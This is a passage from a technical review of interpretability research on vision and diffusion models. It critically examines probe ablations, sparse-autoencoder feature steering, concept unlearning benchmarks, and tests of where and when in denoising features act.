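A null result can also occur because later layers rebuild what the experimenter removed. Sanghavi's *From Edges to Depth* reports a possible example in a vision transformer. In 20 pairs of photographs with very different depths, Sanghavi replaced the activation component along the depth probe's direction with that of the other photograph. One layer after a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect on the predicted depth remained, compared with only 12% after a swap at layer 1. Some of this decline may occur simply because each layer has its own probe, and the probes' directions need not match.

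### A depth direction and ten random ones

Sanghavi also projected the depth probe's direction out of the activations and compared the result with the removal of ten random directions. At layer 8, the average error of the depth predictions rose from 0.88 to 1.60 metres. With random directions it stayed at 0.87 metres. Over all layers, removing the probe's direction raised the error by 49% to 165%, and the paper puts the effect of random directions at under 1%. (Its own figures imply about 9% at the input layer and 1.6% at layer 6.)

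These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because they follow almost entirely from how a linear probe works. The probe predicts w · h + b. After the projection, w · h is zero at every patch, so the probe predicts the same depth, b, everywhere in every photograph. Its error is bound to rise, by an amount that depends on how close b is to the depths in the data. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to w, so removing it will usually leave the predictions almost unchanged.

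Sanghavi acknowledges that the experiment shows only that the probe depends on the direction, and that testing the transformer would require measuring its classifications. For an image generator, the equivalent test is to judge the finished picture.

### Refitting the probe after removal

Jiang argues that even a test of the model's own output can mislead if it removes only one direction. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no answer y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Projecting out that entry leaves (0, y), and a newly trained probe can still recover y perfectly from the second entry. The model fails if the next layer reads the first entry and works as before if it reads the second. In both cases the layer still contains y, so neither outcome shows whether the model could work without it.

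To check for this, Jiang trained small sequence models on three tasks and refitted a probe after each removal. In the parity task, a model reads zeros and ones and outputs at each point whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the bracket task, it outputs how deeply the brackets are nested. In the third task, it tracks a series of permutations. For a transformer on the bracket task, removing the single direction reduced performance by close to a third, but the refitted probe was still 100% accurate, the same as the original.

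A stricter test removes directions until no linear probe does better than chance. Jiang fitted a probe, projected out its direction, and repeated this on what remained. He then deleted all these directions at once while the model was running, and compared the loss in performance with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. He measured each loss as a share of the original performance above chance, so a fall from 100% to 60% counts as an 80% loss if guessing gives 50%.

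On the parity and permutation tasks, removing the whole set of directions reduced performance by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random sets reduced it by at most 3.9%. Removing one direction had reduced it by at most 4.9%, which by itself would have suggested that the models hardly used the information.

This comparison works only when the number of deleted directions is well below the size of the layer. On the bracket task, Jiang's procedure reached its limit of 100 directions in layers with only 128 entries, and deleting 100 random directions reduced the transformer's performance by 59%. With 32 directions, the drop was 83% for probe directions and 4% for random ones. The random sets matched the probe sets only in the number of directions, and Jiang matched variance only in the single-direction tests. The probe sets may hold much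 more of the activations' variance than the random sets, as most of the single probe directions did.

One of the models, a network trained on the parity task, gave a more convincing null result. After Jiang removed 23 directions from it, a new probe was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, but the network still solved the task. It evidently didn't depend on a linearly readable copy of the answer at that layer, though it could have used a nonlinear one, which this procedure doesn't remove.

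Jiang's argument can be applied to tiger texture in a generator. If removing one feature makes the stripes disappear and removing comparable features does not, the network relies on that feature, even if a probe can still find the texture elsewhere. If the stripes survive, the network may still use texture information at that layer. Refitting a texture probe after the ablation would show whether that information was removed.

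### Removing styles and objects with SAeUron

Cywiński and Deja developed *SAeUron* to stop Stable Diffusion 1.5 from producing chosen styles and objects. For each concept and denoising step, they rank features with the same kind of score as RIEBench, comparing pictures of the concept with other pictures. They keep only the features with extremely high scores. Out of 20,480 features, this leaves one per step for a style and an average of 1.9 for an object.

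The intervention applies wherever a selected feature's coefficient c exceeds the feature's average over a validation set. There it replaces c by

γ · μ · c

where μ is the feature's average coefficient in pictures of the concept and γ is a negative number. The rest of the activation stays the same, including the SAE's reconstruction error. Cywiński and Deja call this ablation, but the coefficient does not stop at zero. If μ is 0.1 and c is 2, then γ = −1 gives −0.2, which is close to plain removal. With γ = −30 the new coefficient is −6, three times as far below zero as it was above.

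They used γ = −1 for all styles and tuned it separately for each object. Four of the 20 objects, including jellyfish and flames, kept −1. The other 16 had values from −5 to −30, with cats and frogs at −30. These values are not directly comparable, because μ differs between features, but they suggest that plain removal may not have been enough for many objects. Redundancy would explain this, since a strong negative push can cancel other features that represent the same object, as in the example with P and Q.

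The test used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects that supplies a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and classifiers for scoring the pictures. The removal score is the share of pictures in which the classifier no longer recognises the unwanted concept. One retention score measures how often the classifiers still recognise other concepts of the same kind. A second measures this for concepts of the other kind, such as objects when the target is a style. Cywiński and Deja compared their method with nine others, including ESD and SalUn, which change the generator's weights.

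| Target and method | Removal | Same kind retained | Other kind retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styles, SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Styles, ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Styles, SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| Objects, SAeUron | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| Objects, ESD | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Objects, SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

SAeUron had the best average of the ten methods for removing styles. Changing one feature per step reliably removed a style and left nearly everything else recognisable. When it removed objects, SAeUron came second on average, well behind SalUn, and the style was no longer recognisable in almost a quarter of the cases. The classifier is unlikely to be the cause, because SalUn retained 99.6% of the styles.

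The removal score also has a weakness that appeared when Cywiński and Deja attacked their own method. They used 40 rounds of optimisation to search for a short prompt prefix that would bring the unwanted concept back. The removal score for styles barely changed, while the one for objects fell sharply. They attribute the fall to the classifier, which has to name some object even if the picture contains none. If it guessed at random among 20 objects, it would name the removed one 5% of the time, and in 40 independent guesses it would do so at least once with 87% probability. The pictures' CLIP similarity to the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240, which supports this explanation.

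The classifier must pick from a fixed set of labels, so it can also take a distorted cat for a dog, which counts as a successful removal. The benchmark compares SAeUron with other unlearning methods, not with the same negative push applied to other active features, so the removal score alone doesn't show how much the choice of feature mattered.

Another test used an SAE trained on only half of the styles. Removal succeeded in 99.8% of pictures for styles in the SAE's training data and in 51.0% for the rest. Retention of the styles that were not being removed also fell, from 99.2% to 67.4%. For an unfamiliar style, the highest-scoring feature may well be one that several styles share, and suppressing it would harm all of them.

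According to *SAEmnesia* (2025), a later unlearning method that trains its SAE with supervision, SAeUron's unsupervised training can spread a concept over several features, so removing the concept takes more computation. If so, selecting one or two features may miss part of the concept, and a high removal score does not necessarily mean that those features represented all of it.

### Style suppression in D-Scope

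Xu and colleagues adapted SAeUron's procedure to SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, with one feature for each style. They didn't tune the strength. They multiplied the coefficient by minus the feature's average in pictures of the style, instead of by γ · μ, so the strength depends on the scale of the coefficients. An average of 0.01 brings the coefficient almost to zero, while an average of 5 makes it negative and five times as large in magnitude.

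The UnlearnCanvas classifier recognised fewer than 10% of the styles in pictures from these generators, so the team trained a new classifier for each generator. They kept the ten styles that both classifiers recognised reliably and generated 40 pictures per style, using five starting noises for each of eight objects. In the two dictionaries they highlight, removing the right feature suppressed its style in roughly half of the pictures, and the classifiers still recognised about 95% or more of the other styles.

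The averages hide large differences between styles. The table gives the share of pictures in which the classifier no longer recognised the style after the team suppressed either that style's feature or another style's.

| Style | SANA-Sprint, own feature | SANA-Sprint, other feature | Nitro, own feature | Nitro, other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 100.0% | 7.5% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| Van Gogh | 100.0% | 0.0% | 52.5% | 0.0% |
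| Blossom Season | 70.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Neon Lines | 2.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Red Blue Ink | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After ablation, the Neon Lines style barely changed in SANA-Sprint but nearly disappeared in Nitro. The SANA-Sprint feature may be mislabeled, other features may also carry the style, or the intervention may have been too weak. Removing sets of features and repeating the test at several strengths would help distinguish these explanations.

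The mismatched feature is a useful control, but it's weaker than it looks from its low scores. The SANA-Sprint classifier missed Blossom Season in 10% of pictures and Mosaic in 7.5%, both with the mismatched intervention and with no intervention. The rates with and without it are the same for all ten styles in both generators, so the mismatched intervention apparently made no difference to the classifier on these pictures.

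This probably happened because the intervention applies only where a feature's coefficient exceeds a threshold, and the coefficient of a Van Gogh feature seldom does in a mosaic. The control therefore supports the claim that the features respond to particular styles. It doesn't rule out that an equally large change in another direction, applied where the mosaic feature is active, would also disrupt the mosaic.

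The classifier can also overstate how well an ablation removed a style. Xu and colleagues show pictures that the classifier assigned to another style even though brushwork, mosaic structure or etched lines were still visible.

### Objects that move and details that vanish

In RIEBench, SAE features were weakest at removing whole objects. Surkov and colleagues found that in the 43 prompt pairs of the "delete object" category, the object often moved elsewhere in the picture instead of disappearing.

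This outcome is plausible because the team subtracted features only inside the object's outline. The prompt still asked for the object, and the network could use the prompt at every other position. The features may well have been necessary for drawing the object in its original place. Testing whether the network needs them to draw the object at all would require suppressing them across the whole grid.

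Shabalin and colleagues tried negative steering on FLUX, subtracting a feature's direction instead of adding it. This worked in some cases, but it removed only small details and needed much more complex prompts than positive steering. They report no scores, so it's unclear how often it failed.

FLUX can restore a missing object in several ways. The team changed the image tokens, so the text tokens still described the object and later layers could use them. Other features in the same layer may also have carried the object. Subtracting a fixed amount also may not remove a feature exactly, because it can leave part of a strong feature in place and push an inactive one below zero. The poor results therefore provide little evidence that the network needs any single FLUX feature to draw an object, but they don't refute the features' labels.

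## Testing where in the image a feature acts

An activation map can show that a feature is active where its concept appears, for example on a tiger and not on the grass. It does not show that changing the feature would alter only that part of the image. In RIEBench, Surkov and colleagues subtracted features inside an object's outline, and the object often appeared somewhere else. The features may well have been active in the right place, but removing them also changed the image outside it.

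### How a local change spreads

Self-attention connects all grid positions, so a change at one position can affect the whole image at the next self-attention layer. Suppose the attention weights from a patch of grass to four positions on a tiger are 10% each, and steering shifts the value vectors at those four positions by v. Even if the attention weights stay the same, the output for the grass shifts by 0.4v. The weights will usually change too, because they depend on the activations. Later layers repeat the process. In a U-Net, convolutions also blend neighbouring positions, and in a multi-step model the altered noisy latent becomes the input to the next denoising step. In FLUX, the change can also spread through the text tokens.

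A good generator should produce some of this spread. A feature for a low sun should lengthen shadows across the scene, and if a feature turns a dress red, the dress's reflection in a mirror should turn red too. A test of locality therefore needs a label that implies how far the effect should reach. "Tiger texture" implies a local change, but "sunset" does not.

Attention also complicates the first claim, because it lets an activation carry information from elsewhere in the picture. For the prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, Surkov and colleagues found a feature in down.2.1 that was active on the suit. Its other top images suggested that it responds to costumed characters in festive scenes, although someone who looked only at the map of where it was active would probably have labelled it "suit".

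### Scoring activation maps against masks

The usual score for the first claim is intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area. Bau and colleagues used it for units in their generators. Computing IoU first requires a threshold on the map's coefficients to separate active cells from inactive ones.

In an invented example on a 16 × 16 grid, a cat covers 40 of the 256 cells. The table shows how the score depends on the threshold.

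| Threshold | Active cells | Active cells on the cat | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50 | 30 | 30 / 60 = 0.50 |
| Medium | 24 | 22 | 22 / 42 = 0.52 |
| High | 10 | 10 | 10 / 40 = 0.25 |

At the high threshold, every active cell lies on the cat, but the score is the lowest because those cells cover only a quarter of the cat, as they might if the feature represented cats' faces. Reporting specificity and sensitivity separately would show this (60% and 75% at the zero threshold, 100% and 25% at the high one). The researcher should also choose the threshold using other images, since picking the best threshold for each image inflates the score.

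A score of 0.50 is well above the roughly 0.1 that 50 active cells scattered at random would score against this mask. But random cells are too easy a baseline, because main objects tend to be near the centre. In the earlier example, the main object covers each of 64 central positions in 90% of images and each of the other 192 in 10%. A map that marks those 64 cells in every picture shares an average of 57.6 cells with the object, out of 83.2 covered by either, for an IoU of about 0.69. A more useful baseline is to score the feature's map from one picture against the mask from another.

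The grid also limits how high the score can be. If a square badge 48 pixels wide is centred where four of the 32-pixel cells meet, the best possible score is 48² / 64² = 0.56, from a map that marks all four cells. Shrinking the mask to the same grid before scoring avoids this penalty.

*ConceptAttention* applies segmentation scores to diffusion transformers, but it starts from words and uses no SAE. A user supplies words such as "cat" and "sky". The method passes them through the network alongside the prompt without letting them influence the picture, then compares the attention layers' output for each word with the output at each image position. The resulting maps outline objects more sharply than ordinary cross-attention maps, the natural baseline. This supports the claim that the network's activations encode where a named concept appears, but it doesn't show that any single SAE feature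 does. Each word's map also depends on which other words the user supplies, because the words compete for each position.

*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the places where SAE features are active predict the final composition of the scene surprisingly well, even before the first denoising step is complete. Predicting the composition this early is a stricter test than matching an object that is already visible, though the bias towards the centre could also improve these predictions.

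Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, found that sparse autoencoders reliably detect and localise concepts in a diffusion model's activations, but that intervening on their features often pushes activations out of their normal range and causes severe visual artefacts.

### Features that respond to a position

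Some features may have a stable, compact map without responding to any object. Among the most active features for the sloth prompt, Surkov and colleagues list one in up.0.0 for the right part of the image and one in mid.0 that is mostly active on the image border. Other features depend on position within something else, such as the left part of faces. In their conference slides, Surkov and colleagues also label one feature "highest in a group". Kim, Kim and colleagues found specialised types for spatial position among 6,600 SAE features from vision transformers, so position features are not unique to generators.

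One way to look for position features is to average a feature's coefficient at each cell over many unrelated images, then calculate the share of its total variance that these averages explain. The share is 100% for a feature that is active on the right half of every picture, and close to zero for a cat feature that appears rarely and anywhere. But a high share alone does not identify a position feature. In the centred example above, a feature that tracked the main object perfectly would have a total variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The differences between central and outer cells would account for 0.12 of this, or 57%, although the feature responds only to the object.

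Moving the object separates the two more reliably. With a multi-step model, a researcher could take two crops of a larger photograph, one with a face on the left and one with it on the right, add noise to both, and compare the activation maps. A further picture could have a vase in place of the face. These are the results one would expect from four kinds of feature:

| Feature | The face moves to the right | A vase replaces the face |
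|---|---|---|
| Left part of the image | Map stays on the left | Map stays on the left |
| Left border of the main object | Map moves with the face | Map follows the vase's left border |
| Left part of faces | Map moves with the face | Feature becomes inactive |
| Faces | Map moves with the face | Feature becomes inactive |

The last two rows look the same in this test, but their maps differ within the face, so aligning the faces and then averaging the maps would distinguish the two rows. A one-step model starts from pure noise, so the researcher would have to generate many pictures and select ones with the object in different places.

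The second claim is harder to test for a position feature, because it is unclear from the label "right part of the image" what should change when the feature gets stronger. Surkov and colleagues weakened and strengthened the nine up.0.0 features and saw the expected effect for six, including those for collars and suit buttons, but not for the feature for the right part of the image or two others. The network may use the position feature only in combination with other features, or the feature may merely reflect the position information that linear probes can read from these blocks.

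### Pixel change inside and outside the active region

Surkov and colleagues tested the second claim for all four SDXL Turbo blocks. For each feature, they took pictures from the top 5% and scaled the feature in proportion to its own activation, with β set to −10, −5, 5 or 10. They then compared how much the pixels changed inside and outside the region where the feature was active, on the same 765-point scale as in their colour test. They defined the outside as the patches where the feature's coefficient is zero, and the inside as those where its activation is higher than in half of the image's patches.

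The table gives each pair of numbers in the published order.

| β | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 148.2 / 116.0 | 69.2 / 32.2 | 105.3 / 38.4 | 125.0 / 26.8 |
| −5 | 124.2 / 94.4 | 39.4 / 18.5 | 77.7 / 23.7 | 73.1 / 16.4 |
| 5 | 101.4 / 78.7 | 33.2 / 15.2 | 63.6 / 23.3 | 68.6 / 21.9 |
| 10 | 128.9 / 105.6 | 59.9 / 29.8 | 88.6 / 37.1 | 98.9 / 34.7 |

It is unclear which number measures the change inside the area where the feature is active and which measures the change outside it. The caption gives the order as outside/inside, which would mean that features in every block change the picture more where they are inactive. But the text concludes that features in up.0.0 and up.0.1 act more strongly where they are active. The October 2025 version, which carries the NeurIPS 2025 notice, does not resolve the contradiction. It keeps the numbers and conclusion of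 an earlier version, and now states the outside/inside order in the caption as well as in the text.

The caption probably has the order reversed. Scaling a feature in proportion to its activation adds nothing where the activation is zero, so any change at inactive positions must spread from active ones. If the caption were right, setting β to −10 in up.0.1 would change the inactive positions almost five times as much as the active ones. That would also contradict the team's example images, in which local edits with up.0.1 features leave most of the image unchanged. Only a corrected table or a repeat of the measurement can settle which order is correct, and any citation of these numbers as evidence of locality should mention the problem.

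If the first number is the inside one, then at β = 5 the inside changes 1.3 times as much as the outside for down.2.1, 2.2 times for mid.0, 2.7 times for up.0.0 and 3.1 times for up.0.1. This is the order of the blocks in the network, and the ratio rises in that order at all four strengths. This may be because a change in a later block has fewer layers left in which to spread, regardless of what the features mean. Adding an equally large push along a random direction, or along another feature's direction, at the same positions would show how much of the locality comes from the block. Without this control, a ratio above 1 is weak evidence about a feature, because almost any push is likely to have its largest effect where the experimenter applies it.

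The changes outside are also fairly large. With k = 10, replacing a block's output with its SAE reconstruction changed pixels by an average of 65.0 for down.2.1 and 39.8 for up.0.1. With β = 5, the smaller value in the table is 78.7 for down.2.1, which is more than the change from reconstruction, and 21.9 for up.0.1, which is about half of it. The comparison is rough because the images differ.

These strengths are far from ordinary use, since β = 10 turns a coefficient c into 11c and β = −10 turns it into −9c. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15 as cases where activations may diverge from what the network normally produces. Removing the feature (β = −1) could have a more or less local effect, but the table doesn't report it.

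Another difficulty is that the definition of the inside, read literally, often won't exclude weak activations as intended. If a feature is active in 30% of the patches, even its weakest active patch exceeds the 70% that are at zero, so every active patch counts as inside. Because the team ranks images by average activation, the top 5% also tend to be pictures that the feature nearly fills. The outside may then be a narrow strip next to the active region, where spillover is likely to be strongest.

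### Change outside the target mask in D-Scope

Xu and colleagues measured locality with LPIPS outside the target object, using a mask from the segmentation model SAM 3. With their best SANA-Sprint dictionary, the average change outside the object was 0.1656 for a single feature and 0.1474 for the dense reference direction. The single feature changed the surroundings about 12% more while achieving 86% of the reference's target gain. On this benchmark, the sparse feature was less precise, even though the dense direction contains every average difference between the two pictures of the object, relevant or not.

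Contrastive queries raised the target gain in every comparison with direct queries, but they did not consistently reduce the change outside the mask. Finding the right feature for "red" affects the dress, but how much the change spreads to the wall behind it depends on how later layers use the altered positions.

Choosing each case's strength by target gain alone may exaggerate the change outside the target. In one of the paper's examples, raising ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 brought no further gain for the target but nearly doubled the LPIPS distance outside it. A tiny difference in SigLIP 2 similarity can lead to choosing the more destructive of two strengths. Choosing the lowest strength that reaches, say, 90% of the best gain would show more fairly how local a feature's effect can be. The dense reference went through the same selection, so comparing it with the features at equal target gain would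 also be more informative than comparing the two averages.

### Choosing the region

A feature's own activation map is the natural region for testing whether the feature acts where it is active, but this test doesn't check the feature's label. If a supposed cat feature is also active on the sofa, a change to the sofa counts as a change inside the region, and the feature looks local. If a feature is active everywhere, there is no outside region in which to measure changes.

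An external mask, as in D-Scope, ties the test to a named object. But the test can't show whether the feature would have been active there, because the intervention pushes every masked position equally. The mask also comes from the unedited picture and stays fixed. When a closed umbrella opens, much of the canopy lies outside the old outline, so a successful edit counts as damage to the surroundings. The edge of the mask adds further error because the intervention works on whole grid cells. On a grid with cells 32 pixels wide, a square object 320 pixels wide can touch 11 cells in each direction. If all of these cells are pushed, the intervention covers 352 × 352 pixels, which is 21% more area than the object.

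By drawing a region by hand, a person can add a feature where it would never be active by itself, such as tiger texture on a pirate. In the demonstration tool by Surkov and colleagues, users paint the region onto a generated picture and can vary the brush and the strength. The team made similar adjustments in its own examples, painting tiger texture over a cat but not its ears, and adding an ear feature with a strength of 5 for the pirate and 3 for the cat. These pictures show that a local edit is possible, but not how many regions and strengths failed first, or whether the edit stayed local because of the feature or because someone drew the region where the change would fit. Fixing the strength beforehand and placing regions of the same size at random would give a success rate that doesn't depend on the painter's skill.

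## Testing when in denoising a feature acts

An experimenter who steers a multi-step generator has to choose the denoising steps as well as the region. A feature's label may hold only at some steps. The network receives the step number and a latent that gets less noisy at each step, so a direction that represents sneakers early may represent something else later. The picture also becomes harder to change, so even a direction that keeps its meaning can move an object only before the layout is settled.

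A feature may also respond most clearly to something in the image when changing the feature can no longer affect it. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at three of its 50 steps and used the active features to predict where objects would appear in the finished picture. At the first step, features from the narrow middle of the U-Net predicted the objects' masks with an average IoU of about 0.26. Accuracy rose until about halfway and then levelled off, as it did for the depth and foreground probes, which improved early and then changed little. The features outlined objects best at the last step, but adding or subtracting them then no longer moved anything in the picture.

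### Four kinds of dictionary

Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each step. Each dictionary can fit the activations of its own step, but its features have no fixed relation to the features in the other dictionaries. To follow a concept over time, they matched features by their labels, which list the objects that overlap with a feature's activation map. If two matched features have different effects, either the concept's role has changed or the match is wrong. *Revelio* (2024) also trains SAEs on activations from different layers and steps, but it first pools each image's activations into a single vector, so its features have no activation maps.

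A dictionary shared across steps avoids the matching. Surkov and colleagues trained theirs on SDXL Turbo's one-step images, then used it unchanged on four-step SDXL Turbo and 20-step SDXL. Its explained variance stayed high throughout, and after the first few steps the coefficients changed little from one step to the next. This is encouraging, but small changes between neighbouring steps can add up. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18°, so five such changes in the same direction would total about 90° and could leave two sets of coefficients with no active feature in common. Comparing the first step with the last would show how much the coefficients change overall.

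Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, share one dictionary but adjust its input to the step:

x_mod = x · (1 + scale) + shift

The scale and shift depend on the step. If the same content gives an entry of 2 at an early step and 6 at a late one, multiplying the early entry by 3 makes the two equal, so the same encoder weights work for both. But the adjustment treats every entry separately, so it can't correct for a concept that moves to different entries. On held-out PixArt activations, it modestly reduced the mean squared error, from 0.0123 to 0.0102.

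Huang and colleagues also found that the features change abruptly at the step where contours form. They penalised differences between neighbouring steps during training, so smooth changes elsewhere may partly result from that penalty. The abrupt change shows when the activations reorganise, but not how any one feature affects the picture at that point.

The fourth option is to train on whole trajectories, the sequences of activations at one image position from the first step to the last. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) give each feature one coefficient per trajectory and a separate decoder vector for every recorded step. A feature can then keep its identity while its direction changes. But the encoder needs activations from the entire run, so the coefficients can be computed only after the generator has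 finished the picture.

### Interventions at early, middle and final steps

Tinaz and colleagues divided denoising into an early window (the first 40%), a middle window (the next 40%) and a final window (the last 20%). With evenly spaced steps, these contain 20, 20 and 10 steps. In each window, they changed the output of the U-Net's middle block using features from the dictionary for that stage.

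To test layout, they tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. They took every feature whose label included the object's name, added it inside that quarter and subtracted it elsewhere. They did this for ten objects and all four quarters, and counted a success if a segmentation model found the object's centre in the right quarter, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

To test style, the researchers added a feature at every image position. They chose three features from the middle dictionary, representing a cartoon look, beach scenes and paintings, and used the closest matches at the other stages. They tested 1,000 prompts and counted an edit as successful if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the concept by any amount.

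| Window | Object in the right quarter | Style edits that succeed | Average gain in CLIP similarity | LPIPS distance in the style test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(The paper's running text swaps the early and final results for style. The figures above follow its table.)

The example pictures fit this pattern. Early style edits rearranged the scene but did not apply the intended style, while middle edits changed the style and left the objects in place. When the team tried to move a large book to the top left with a middle-window edit, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in the top left turned into another book. The label "book" still described what the features produced, but the features could no longer control the layout.

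However, the windows also differed in edit strength. For the layout test, the team used 4,000 in the early window, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. Taken literally, the formula multiplies these numbers by the length of the coefficient vector at each position, so the early push was very large. The team thinks it needed such a strong push because information can bypass the edited block through the U-Net's skip connections and the unprompted pass. A stronger push in the middle might not have helped, since those edits already distorted the pictures, but plotting success against strength for every window would settle the question.

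The team also changed the dictionary when it changed the window. An early failure on style could mean that the generator can't adopt a style that early, or that the early "cartoon" feature was a poor match for the middle one. Testing all three dictionaries in all three windows would distinguish these explanations.

The success rates for style also need a baseline, because an irrelevant change would raise CLIP similarity about half the time. A rate of 69% is therefore not impressive. The final window may also look worse than it should, because final edits had fewer steps in which to act and changed the pictures much less. Dividing the average gain by the LPIPS distance gives 0.011 for early edits, 0.055 for middle ones and 0.053 for final ones, so final edits added about as much style as middle ones for the same amount of visible change. This comparison is rough, because LPIPS and CLIP similarity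 need not rise in proportion. In the team's cartoon example, even strong final edits produced only minor changes in texture, but the average results don't show that style features stop working at the end.

### Windows on SDXL and FLUX

Surkov and colleagues kept the feature's direction fixed and varied only the steps at which they applied it. On 25-step SDXL, they steered in five windows of five steps each. They also steered from step 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 to the end. Features from up.0.1, the block associated with colour and style, began to take effect in later windows than features from down.2.1, which is associated with composition. Steering that started later also preserved more of the original picture.

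The result for later starts is hard to interpret because an intervention from step 20 to the end covers five steps, while one from step 0 covers 25. The five-step windows are more informative because features from both blocks have the same number of steps left after a given window, so the remaining time alone can't explain why one works and the other doesn't. However, the team judged these pictures by eye and gives no scores. A style feature that seems inactive in an early window may also need a stronger intervention.

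Artefacts appeared when Shabalin and colleagues steered FLUX at all seven steps instead of the first five. One explanation is that steering in the last steps leaves no time for unnatural activations to be corrected. Another is that the direction no longer fits the activations at those steps. The team trained most of its SAEs on one-step pictures, whose activations come from pure noise, and did not study later steps. A third is that steering at seven steps adds more in total than steering at five. The team could separate timing from total strength by steering at the last five steps, or at all seven with five-sevenths of the strength.

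### Training on what the previous step does not predict

Neighbouring steps have similar activations, which makes it hard for an SAE trained on whole trajectories to show when a feature acts. Once a fox has appeared, for example, it stays in the activations until the end, so a fox feature must help reconstruct it at every later step and seems to act at all of them. Yeung and colleagues wanted features that show when something new enters, so their method, ReSAE, removes from each step's activations whatever can be predicted from the previous step.

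They recorded activations from the U-Net's middle block in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six steps, about ten steps apart. For each image position and each of the five transitions between recorded steps, they fitted a linear prediction of the activation a_i from the previous one and kept the remainder:

r_i = a_i − (W_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

The predictions captured 67% of the variance after the first recorded step, compared with 57% for assuming no change. The team joined the first activation and the five remainders into one long vector per position and trained the SAE on these vectors. The SAE had 3,840 features, with an average of 50 active per trajectory.

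In a toy version, the activation is a single number, the prediction is always half the previous value, and the generator adds 4 at the third step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Remainder | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An SAE trained on the first row has to rebuild four nonzero values, while one trained on the second row has to rebuild only one. The second row contains the same information, because anyone can recover the activations by running the predictions forward. The same calculation turns a feature's decoder vectors u_i into its trajectory d_i:

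d_i = W_i · d_(i−1) + u_i

The trajectory starts with d_1 = u_1. A toy feature with u_3 = 1 and zeros elsewhere enters once and then persists in the activations, with the trajectory 0, 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. To steer with a ReSAE feature, an experimenter adds its trajectory value for the current step.

ReSAE explained 31% of the variance of the remainders, while an SAE trained on raw trajectories explained 18%. For the activations themselves, ReSAE explained 47% and the raw-trajectory SAE 58%. Each SAE did better on its own training target, so the totals don't show which is more useful. At the last transition alone, the raw-trajectory SAE explained only 3% of the remainder and ReSAE 25%, so the raw-trajectory SAE represents almost nothing that enters late in denoising.

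ReSAE's features are also more concentrated in time. In 64% of them, at least three-fifths of the change falls on a single transition, compared with 4% for the raw-trajectory SAE. This comparison favours ReSAE because the team measured the change after subtracting the linear predictions. With plain differences between neighbouring steps, the gap narrows to 59% against 37%.

A precise time profile doesn't make a feature easy to label. The team used a fixed rule to pick eight late features, and only one had an object common to all six of its top images (necklaces on display busts).

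### Switching the prompt at a known step

Researchers seldom know when a feature should act, so they can't check claims about its timing. Yeung and colleagues created a case with a known answer by changing the prompt during generation.

They took 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench, such as one that changes a cat into a tiger. For each pair, they generated one picture with the first prompt throughout, then four more from the same noise, switching to the second prompt at step 9, 19, 29 or 39 of 50. They encoded the trajectories and computed how much each feature's coefficient differed from the unswitched run, averaged over the object. They trained a linear classifier to identify the switch step from these 3,840 differences, putting all four switched runs from a pair in either the training data or the test data. With four possible steps, chance accuracy is 25%.

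An early switch changes the picture much more than a late one, so a classifier could do well just by measuring the total size of the differences. The team therefore repeated the test after rescaling each set of differences to length 1, so that only the pattern of changes across features remained.

| What the classifier receives | Original differences | Rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReSAE features | 45% | 54% |
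| Raw-trajectory SAE features | 31% | 27% |
| Prediction remainders, without an SAE | 53% | 60% |

Rescaling lowered the raw-trajectory SAE's result almost to chance and improved ReSAE's. The time of the switch can therefore be read from which ReSAE features change, and ReSAE preserves most of the timing information that a linear classifier can find in the remainders.

Separate dictionaries for each step, also trained on the remainders, scored higher still, at 63% on the original differences. This is almost automatic, because each feature belongs to one step, so a list of changed features already shows which steps they came from. A single dictionary shared by all steps reached 35%. When the classifier could use only the five most informative features, the separate dictionaries (42%) and ReSAE (40%) were about level, ahead of the raw-trajectory SAE (33%) and the shared dictionary (32%). ReSAE's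 advantage over the raw-trajectory SAE also depends on dictionary size. With four times as many features and the classifier using all of them, ReSAE scored 35% and the raw-trajectory SAE 33%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The team then tried to estimate the switch time without a classifier. They took the five features whose coefficients changed most and added up their time profiles, weighting larger changes more heavily. They dated the switch to the first transition at which the total reached half of its maximum. The estimate was correct in 60% of the 1,160 cases for ReSAE and in 25% for the raw-trajectory SAE, where it was almost always the first transition.

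The 60% figure depends on how the team calculated it. In the analysis they had specified in advance, they weighted five features by their contribution to the classifier and chose the transition with the highest total. This was correct in 36% of cases for ReSAE and 25% for the raw-trajectory SAE. With profiles based on plain differences between steps, the method without a classifier was correct in 46% of cases. ReSAE led in each version, but by widely varying amounts.

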